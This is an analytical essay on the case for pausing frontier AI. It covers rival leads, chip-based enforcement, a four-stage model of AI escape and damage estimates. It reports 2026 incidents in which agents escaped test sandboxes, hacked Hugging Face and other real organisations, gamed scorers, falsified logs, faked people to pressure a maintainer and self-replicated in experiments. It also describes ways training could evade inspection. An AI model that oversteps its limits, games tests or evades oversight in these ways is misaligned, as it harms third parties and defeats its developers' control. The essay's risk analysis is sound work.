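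Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A national security exemption, for example, could move AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

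### How long a lead would last

Amodei similarly estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Epoch AI puts the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the frontier. The table shows how much of a six-month pause these leads would cover if everyone else kept going at the same speed.

| Follower | Distance behind | Share of the pause covered | Position after six months |
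|---|---|---|---|
| Rival American company | 3 months | half | 3 months ahead |
| Best open models | 4 months | two thirds | 2 months ahead |
| Leading Chinese company, Amodei's low figure | 6 months | all | level |
| Leading Chinese company, Amodei's high figure | 12 months | all | 6 months behind |

A company that paused alone for six months would therefore probably lose its lead halfway through. Rodriguez points out that every week of delay also gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. If every American company paused together, the United States might end the six months level with China or still ahead. However, some of the best open models, such as the Kimi series, are Chinese, so Epoch's figure suggests a smaller gap with China than Amodei's does.

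Followers may also slow down when the leader stops, because they have less to copy. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, since 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's ideas. But Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying would produce it, so the example isn't independent evidence that leads last longer than they seem to. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

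The same model gives a reason to be wary of national rules that slow AI development. If the follower keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk or a delay before new models can assist research makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the risk for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already highly capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous time. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

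The US government has so far prioritized the AI race with China. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed the risks of AI and defended light regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He said the country must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, and that the law already bars companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause.

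A country with a longer lead would lose less by pausing alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to strengthen its negotiating position. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, because governments might regulate badly.

### Stopping the chips

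Supporters of a longer pause want it to bind the rivals too. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which they think could last ten years. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Some of the new chips would have an approved model's weights built into the circuits. As production of the new chips increased, data centres would retire their older ones.

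Three of the researchers, all Berkeley professors, summarise the proposal in Mint. People would keep the economic benefits of current AI, and approved scientists could still train models at internationally supervised sites. The plan addresses part of Belrose's case, since she expected a pause not to cover hardware. It would also prevent much of the overhang. Manufacturers would need time to resume making training chips. That delay could make the restart more gradual, but it could also give governments another reason to postpone the restart.

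Enforcement would rely on how few companies can make the best chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing them, and each machine is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. It concludes that a plant for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

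Chips that companies already own are a harder problem. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, partly because businesses report it to reduce their taxes. Smuggled chips leave fewer records. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

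Hiding a frontier training run would be much harder than hiding a few chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a site larger than Central Park. He says China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Someone trying to go well beyond Astra would have to keep a huge data centre busy for months while convincing inspectors that it was only serving customers.

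Smaller improvements after pretraining are easier to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read but not change internal messages, code and records of computer use. This would let them check limits on reinforcement learning or on AI systems doing research by themselves, which they couldn't do by counting chips. But each country would have to let its main rival monitor its researchers' work.

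Simpler rules might be enough for a short American pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers until better rules are ready.

The hardwired pause paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has. It shows how willing governments might pause but leaves open how to make them willing. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he expects it could change quickly if AI-assisted cyberattacks got worse.

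### What better methods do to the limits

Peter Barnett considers limits on training like those Scher and colleagues proposed, with inspectors monitoring large groups of chips and leaving small ones alone. This would be far less intrusive than the police state Matthew Barnett fears, but it would work only while dangerous models need large data centres.

The threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues used is the lowest of the estimates that Peter Barnett cites, and the highest is sixtyfold. If the need falls by a factor of f each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take

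100,000 / fᵗ

chips after t years, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 44,000 | about 13,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 times | about 11,000 | about 410 | 2 |
| 60 times | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Even at the lowest estimate he cites, someone could match Astra with two chips by the end of a ten-year pause. A pause that long therefore seems realistic only if methods improve much more slowly than they do now. They might during a pause, because researchers usually test new methods by training models. The people who proposed the hardwired pause acknowledge that its length depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

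Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably have to do to hold AI back for more than a few months. So few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. But this way of detecting a programme would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Developers may not need to keep their chips together. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those models are small by current standards, but if the methods worked for much larger ones, a developer could spread a forbidden training run across many sites, each too small to trigger an inspection. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the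 memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which inspections begin, which would mean inspecting more people.

Gan estimates how this kind of erosion could affect an agreement between two countries. As computing power grows, a country that secretly resumes training can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. As this time shrinks, both countries need to spend more on monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would have reason to join if it cost twice as much.

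The exact dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, which the hardwired pause is meant to prevent for training. Better methods would still shorten the time a cheater needs, so the countries would have to keep lowering the limit or inspecting more closely throughout the pause.

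## How likely a model is to escape human control

The first condition in the three-part test for a pause is a plausible chance that the model escapes its developers' control. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. News reports often use the phrase more loosely, for any agent that gets out of its test environment. If such an agent stops as soon as an engineer ends its run, that is an incident but not a loss of control in the panel's sense.

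### Four stages of an escape

A lasting escape has four stages. The model acts outside the environment its developer permits. It obtains money and computing power that the developer doesn't control. It survives attempts to shut it down. Finally it grows, by copying itself or gathering resources faster than people can take them away. Let p₁ be the chance that a model passes the first stage, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be its chances of passing each later stage once it has passed the earlier ones. The chance of a complete escape is then

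P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

P can't be larger than the smallest of the four chances. If a model is certain to leave its test environment but has a 1% chance of surviving a shutdown, its chance of escaping is at most 1%.

A model could also escape control without outside money or machines by hiding among the ordinary jobs on its developer's own computers. This became less far-fetched in July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. But a model that stays on its developer's hardware is easier to switch off.

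To escape, a model must be both able and inclined to carry out every stage. Most tests measure only ability, because the testers tell the model to try. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of inclination, because nobody had told the agents to attack real organisations.

### Acting outside the permitted environment

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI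 safety.

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but that isn't the chance that any given agent would attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched. Contact with other agents seems to have made agents much more likely to attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

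Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not raise the agents' scores. It adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved.

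An agent that wants a better score has little reason to keep itself running once the test is over, which is somewhat reassuring about the later stages. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their tasks and begun to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which an agent trying to survive would also want.

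The attack came mostly from an internal research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

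OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, the company's models broke into a total of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left them with access.

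Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In most of the runs, the model probably never found a real system, so this rate is weak evidence of how models behave when they do. The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic hopes the difference reflects better behaviour in more advanced models but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

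A third set of incidents happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

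| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would do this independently, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt made the agent think no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

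Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blames a configuration error for the incidents in his firm's tests and says the firm fixed the problem within a day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed such incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

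Lahav's explanation fits the Anthropic cases well but the Hugging Face attack badly, because the agents in that attack defeated controls that OpenAI had put in place to isolate them. At AISI the open connection was intentional, but what the agents did with it was unexpected. Better configuration would clearly reduce incidents, but it wouldn't change what a model tries to do when it finds a gap in the controls.

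The rates also don't apply to everyday use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. But companies test their newest models before release, often with fewer safeguards, so the most capable models commonly run under the conditions in these incidents.

### Incidents since October

Agents have continued to go beyond their instructions. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked a group of agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, for administrators' credentials and confidential records. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer story, says Epoch logged 36,411 requests in three hours to an address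 it had set up to study them. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

The prompt strongly encouraged this persistence, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions. It is better evidence that blocking a persistent agent once may not stop it.

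OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspects but is not sure that training the model to resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour.

Public reports may cover only a minority of incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had documented 44 incidents across several developers by the summer, but METR's count includes agents that merely faked their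 results.

### Obtaining money and computing power

Models have had mixed success at funding themselves. During one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number it needed, and all of them failed. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that in March 2026, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative.

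Models do better in simplified tests. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting a server. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

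AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. A model would have to carry out all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, whereas RepliBench tests each step separately, often with simulated banks and cloud providers. Like Karnofsky's simpler tests, RepliBench is better at ruling out the full ability to replicate than at confirming it, as AISI acknowledges. It can rule out less as scores rise. The 60% figure is also more than a year old.

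The Hugging Face agents obtained computing power without any money. They took over a computing environment that another company's customer was renting and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. But they still depended on OpenAI. When many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, the attack weakened considerably.

### Surviving attempts to shut it down

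In the July incidents people stopped the agents easily enough once they knew what was happening. Finding out took much longer.

| Incident | Activity began | Developer or tester noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | 19 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April, for the earliest case | 23–24 July | Anthropic found the cases in a review of past runs |
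| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, as California alleges | Staff stopped the run about two hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back online and had a new board.

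Whether this was an escape depends on whether failing to notice what a system is doing counts as being unable to stop it. OpenAI could have ended the runs on any day between 8 and 19 July, but it hadn't noticed what the agents were doing. Stuart Russell says the agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI reports something narrower, that they had administrator access to a research cluster on the day it detected them. OpenAI also isolated the weights of the model chiefly responsible.

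Agents may also make detection harder by falsifying the record of what they are doing, as they did in at least 96 of the transcripts from July. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests of this and found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but they can't rule out having missed something larger. Investigators of a future incident might be less able to trust the logs.

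No one has disclosed a case in which an AI system stayed out of its developer's control despite the developer's efforts to stop it. Anthropic found no sign that its models had copied themselves elsewhere or deliberately tried to leave their test environments. But the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so a lack of complaints from victims isn't good evidence that no AI system is running outside its developer's control. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last.

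### Copying and growing

The best evidence on the last stage comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Each target had one simple weakness and no further defences. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. If refusals count as failures, the figures fall to about 73% and 15%.

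Both models copied Qwen3.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. To copy itself, a frontier model would first have to steal its weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to guard. But models quickly got better at the rest of the task. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

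Open models could copy their own weights, and one that fits on a single data-centre chip did so in 33% of runs. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so the only way to stop such a model from spreading is to find and disable every copy.

To grow, a population of copies has to reproduce faster than people remove it. If each copy makes n attempts to create another before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, the number of copies grows on average only when

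n × s > 1

A larger version of Qwen3.5 succeeded in copying itself to another machine in 19% of runs from the original machine, 9% from the first copy and 6% from the second. At 6%, each copy would need to make at least 17 attempts on average before it was removed to produce one new copy, and well-defended targets would lower the success rate further. In a separate demonstration, one prompt set off a chain of three copies across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. If defenders take days to notice an intrusion, each copy might therefore have time for many attempts.

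Air and colleagues also note that companies have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that call for its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI no longer lets it delay a release. A developer could therefore see the success rate rise without having committed to respond.

### What "plausible" could mean as a number

Companies tend to rate the danger in words rather than numbers. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". An outsider can't tell from these words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The rating also doesn't measure the chance of an escape, since a model could escape without contributing to a catastrophe, and vice versa.

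Regulators in older industries set numerical benchmarks for risk. American and European regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is about a one in 330,000 chance per year for each type of failure. The American nuclear regulator uses one in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core. British safety guidance treats the same figure as roughly the highest annual risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public.

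By these standards a 1% chance of escape each year would be very high. If 20 frontier models each had that chance independently, at least one would escape within a year with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰

or about 18%. At one in 10,000 each, the figure would be 0.2%. The right limit also depends on how much damage an escaped model could do, which may be much less than a reactor accident or much more.

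AI developers lack the accident records to support such small numbers, so they have to rely on tests. When n independent tests produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Anthropic found no model copying itself out in 141,006 runs. Even if those runs were independent and alike, which is a generous assumption, the true rate could be as high as about one in 47,000 per run. A million more runs at that rate would produce about 21 such cases. Clean test results on this scale can't show that a widely used model is as safe as an airliner.

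A pause rule could set the threshold for "plausible" at 1% a year, on the grounds that smaller estimates are mostly guesswork, or at the nuclear benchmark of one in 10,000. The illustration below shows why the choice matters. It covers one developer's strongest model over one year and uses assumed values for every stage.

| Illustration: assumed chance at each stage | Sceptical | Middle | Worried |
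|---|---|---|---|
| Acts outside its permitted environment | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Obtains outside money and computing power | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Survives attempts to shut it down | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Grows | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Complete escape | 0.0009%, or 1 in 110,000 | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 | 11%, or 1 in 9 |

All three columns start from the same 90%, so three people could agree about the Hugging Face attack and still have estimates of the chance of an escape that differ by a factor of more than 12,000. With a limit of 1%, only the worried column would meet the first condition for a pause, but with a limit of one in 10,000 the middle column would too.

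Multiplying stages can also make escape look too unlikely to someone who is unsure which column is right. If there is a 90% chance that the sceptical column is correct and a 10% chance that the worried one is, the overall chance of escape is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the worried column. Averaging the two columns at each stage and then multiplying the averages gives only 0.04%. That figure is too low because the method treats the stages as independent, when a model that is unusually good at obtaining computing power is probably also good at avoiding shutdown.

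The incidents help somewhat in choosing between the columns. A 1% chance of obtaining computing power looks too low for models like those that took over other companies' machines in July. The worried column's 50% chance of surviving a shutdown looks too high for a model that still depends on its developer's hardware, and no frontier model is known to have copied its own weights to outside machines. Roughly the middle column seems most reasonable for late 2026, though there is little evidence for its last two values. With those values, an escape would be plausible by the nuclear benchmark but not by the 1% limit.

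## How the damage would compare with that of rogue human organisations

Criminals and terrorists already do a great deal of harm, and no government shuts down an entire industry to prevent it. Under the second condition of the three-part test, a measure as drastic as a pause is therefore justified only if an escaped AI would add materially to that harm. Applying the condition requires estimating how much harm human groups do now and how much an escaped AI might do, and then deciding how much extra harm is material.

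### What human groups do now

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people on a huge scale. It had money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Aum fell short of the mass murder it intended because it could not make and spread the weapons well enough.

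NotPetya, which many people consider the most damaging cyberattack on record, began in Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies around the world. Western governments linked the hackers who released it to Russian military intelligence. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion.

Ordinary crime costs far more. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85% of the total. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime, so the true figure is higher.

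*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is based mainly on large surveys in which people and businesses report whether they have been victims. GovAI, which published the report, divides the total in its summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, and the report has not gone through formal peer review.

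People disagree about how much extra harm is material. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. But $1 billion would add 0.2% to a total of $500 billion, and that total is too uncertain for anyone to detect such a small increase. A 20% increase, or $100 billion, would be much harder to dismiss.

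### How an escaped AI could support itself

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the team that became METR, describes three abilities an AI would need to grow on its own. It would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, use the money to get more computing power, and install and improve its own software on new machines. The team left out an AI's ability to steal its own weights, since a person might leak or steal them first. They warned that once an AI can spread many copies of itself outside human control, it becomes much harder to put an upper limit on the harm.

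Business email compromise gives a sense of the scale. Criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and persuade a company to send them money, which is mostly a matter of writing convincing messages. Victims reported losing $3 billion to it in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. Suppose escaped AI systems took a tenth of that and spent it all on renting chips at $2 an hour. They could keep

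$300 million / ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 17,000

chips running all year. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 by Fithian's estimate, so the AI systems would struggle to build a frontier successor this way, but they could run thousands of copies of themselves.

Rogue AIs would also have to pay for the chips without a bank or cloud provider stopping them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI that can acquire cryptocurrency can acquire almost any resource, because it can easily exchange the currency for goods and services. But during one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money to buy a phone number.

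An AI that stole only to keep itself running would probably do limited damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works through an example with ten ransomware groups, each of which attacks 200 targets a year. About 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

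Each success earns the group about $165,000, so victims lose nearly five times what the criminals gain. At that ratio, an AI that earned $300 million would do about $1.5 billion in damage. To do $300 billion in damage, it would have to collect about $62 billion in ransoms, or 76 times what victims worldwide paid in 2024. Damage on that scale would more likely come from an AI that disrupted or destroyed systems that many businesses depend on.

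### Amodei's estimate

In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable successors to the Hugging Face agents could mount roughly this kind of attack, taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI becomes more powerful. He gives no probability and doesn't explain how he arrived at the damage figure. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so the claim is still untested.

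Damage of $300 billion would equal 30 NotPetya attacks, or more than half of what cybercrime costs the world in a year. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several security specialists who doubt the scenario. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute points out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off its own model, and anyone running an open model still has to pay for the computing.

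Lee's objection is the strongest of these, but a swarm might partly avoid the expense. A few servers could run the models while thousands of hijacked devices used simpler software to carry out the models' instructions. But defenders would have fewer servers to find. In July, the attack on Hugging Face weakened as soon as many of the runs on OpenAI's own computers ended.

Dhamani's objection applies more to the phrase "entire internet" than to the dollar figure, because an attacker could do enormous damage without taking over most of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. NotPetya spread from the update system of one Ukrainian accounting program. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) relays a Reuters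 report that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a service that distributes code packages for programmers to build into their own products. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there.

No past cyberattack has been nearly as damaging as the largest ones people now worry about. One of the studies listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid, which would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The record of human attacks therefore provides little evidence that Amodei's scenario is likely or unlikely.

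### An expected-damage calculation

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI escapes, and that every escape does $300 billion in damage. Both numbers are assumptions, and the second is generous because many escapes might do very little. The expected damage is

0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion a year

This is less than a third of the damage from NotPetya and about equal to the losses that victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by more than that in a single year, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion. On these figures, an escaped AI would add 0.6% to the cost of global cybercrime, and few people would stop frontier development to prevent that.

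However, the comparison with NotPetya is slightly unfair, because the $3 billion is a yearly average and NotPetya happened once. An attack of that size once a decade would cost an average of $1 billion a year, a third of the figure for the AI. The average also doesn't show how concentrated the losses would be. Society copes with $500 billion of cybercrime a year partly because the losses are spread across many victims and over the whole year. Losing $300 billion in a few weeks, with banks and hospitals failing together, would be much harder to manage.

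### Permanent loss of control

The calculation changes much more if some escapes are irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a loss of control that people could eventually contain, perhaps after great harm, and one that ends in human extinction. It collects 40 scenarios from 130 publications, but only 12 were specific enough for a dollar estimate of the damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

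Let q be the share of escapes that end in extinction, and suppose the rest still do $300 billion in damage. With a 1% yearly chance of escape, the expected damage is

D = 0.01 × [(1 − q) × $300 billion + q × $550 trillion]

| Illustration: share of escapes that end in extinction | Expected damage a year | Part of it due to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.5 billion | 15% |
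| 1 in 1,000 | $8.5 billion | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | $58 billion | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | $553 billion | over 99% |

Extinction accounts for more than half of the expected damage once q is above about 1 in 1,800. Above that level, Amodei's estimate has little influence on the result. If an ordinary escape did $100 billion in damage instead of $300 billion, the figure in the fourth row would fall only from $58 billion to $56 billion. Replacing the 1% chance of escape with the middle estimate of 0.27% would cut every figure by about three quarters, but the figure in the fourth row would still be about $16 billion a year.

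The $550 trillion figure may also be far too low. It comes to about $67,000 for each person now alive, whereas American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and it leaves out future generations. Two people who accept the same evidence about cybercrime and the same chance of escape can reach opposite conclusions about a pause because one thinks q is one in a hundred and the other thinks it is one in a million. They can't settle that disagreement using the incidents so far.

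The word "permanent" can make q seem larger than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that an AI able to replicate reliably could put itself permanently beyond human control, because switching off servers would no longer stop it. But copies of some old computer worms still circulate many years after their release without threatening anyone's survival. An AI that nobody could get rid of might be a similar nuisance, or a large and lasting source of fraud. Stix and colleagues treat persistence and severity as separate qualities but use the same dollar estimate for both, so their chart can't show an AI that is hard to remove and does little harm.

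A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects cyberattacks by AI agents to be big but "likely recoverable if we prepare". An escaped AI would have to do more to make the damage irreversible, such as acquire a biological weapon or build much more capable successors. Evidence that a model could take such a step would support a pause more strongly than a higher estimate of the damage from a botnet.

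### Copies, bodies and deterrence

An escaped AI would also differ from a human group in ways that a dollar estimate doesn't capture. Karnofsky suggests imagining a human expert who can be copied and run at scale, but who works remotely and can't do tasks that depend on physical presence or personal relationships. Aum Shinrikyo had its own buildings and members and still failed at the physical work, which an AI would have to hire or deceive people to do. An agent in the AISI exercise tried to deceive a software maintainer in this way and failed. Human groups can also shelter with allies, and they often know which local officials will take a bribe.

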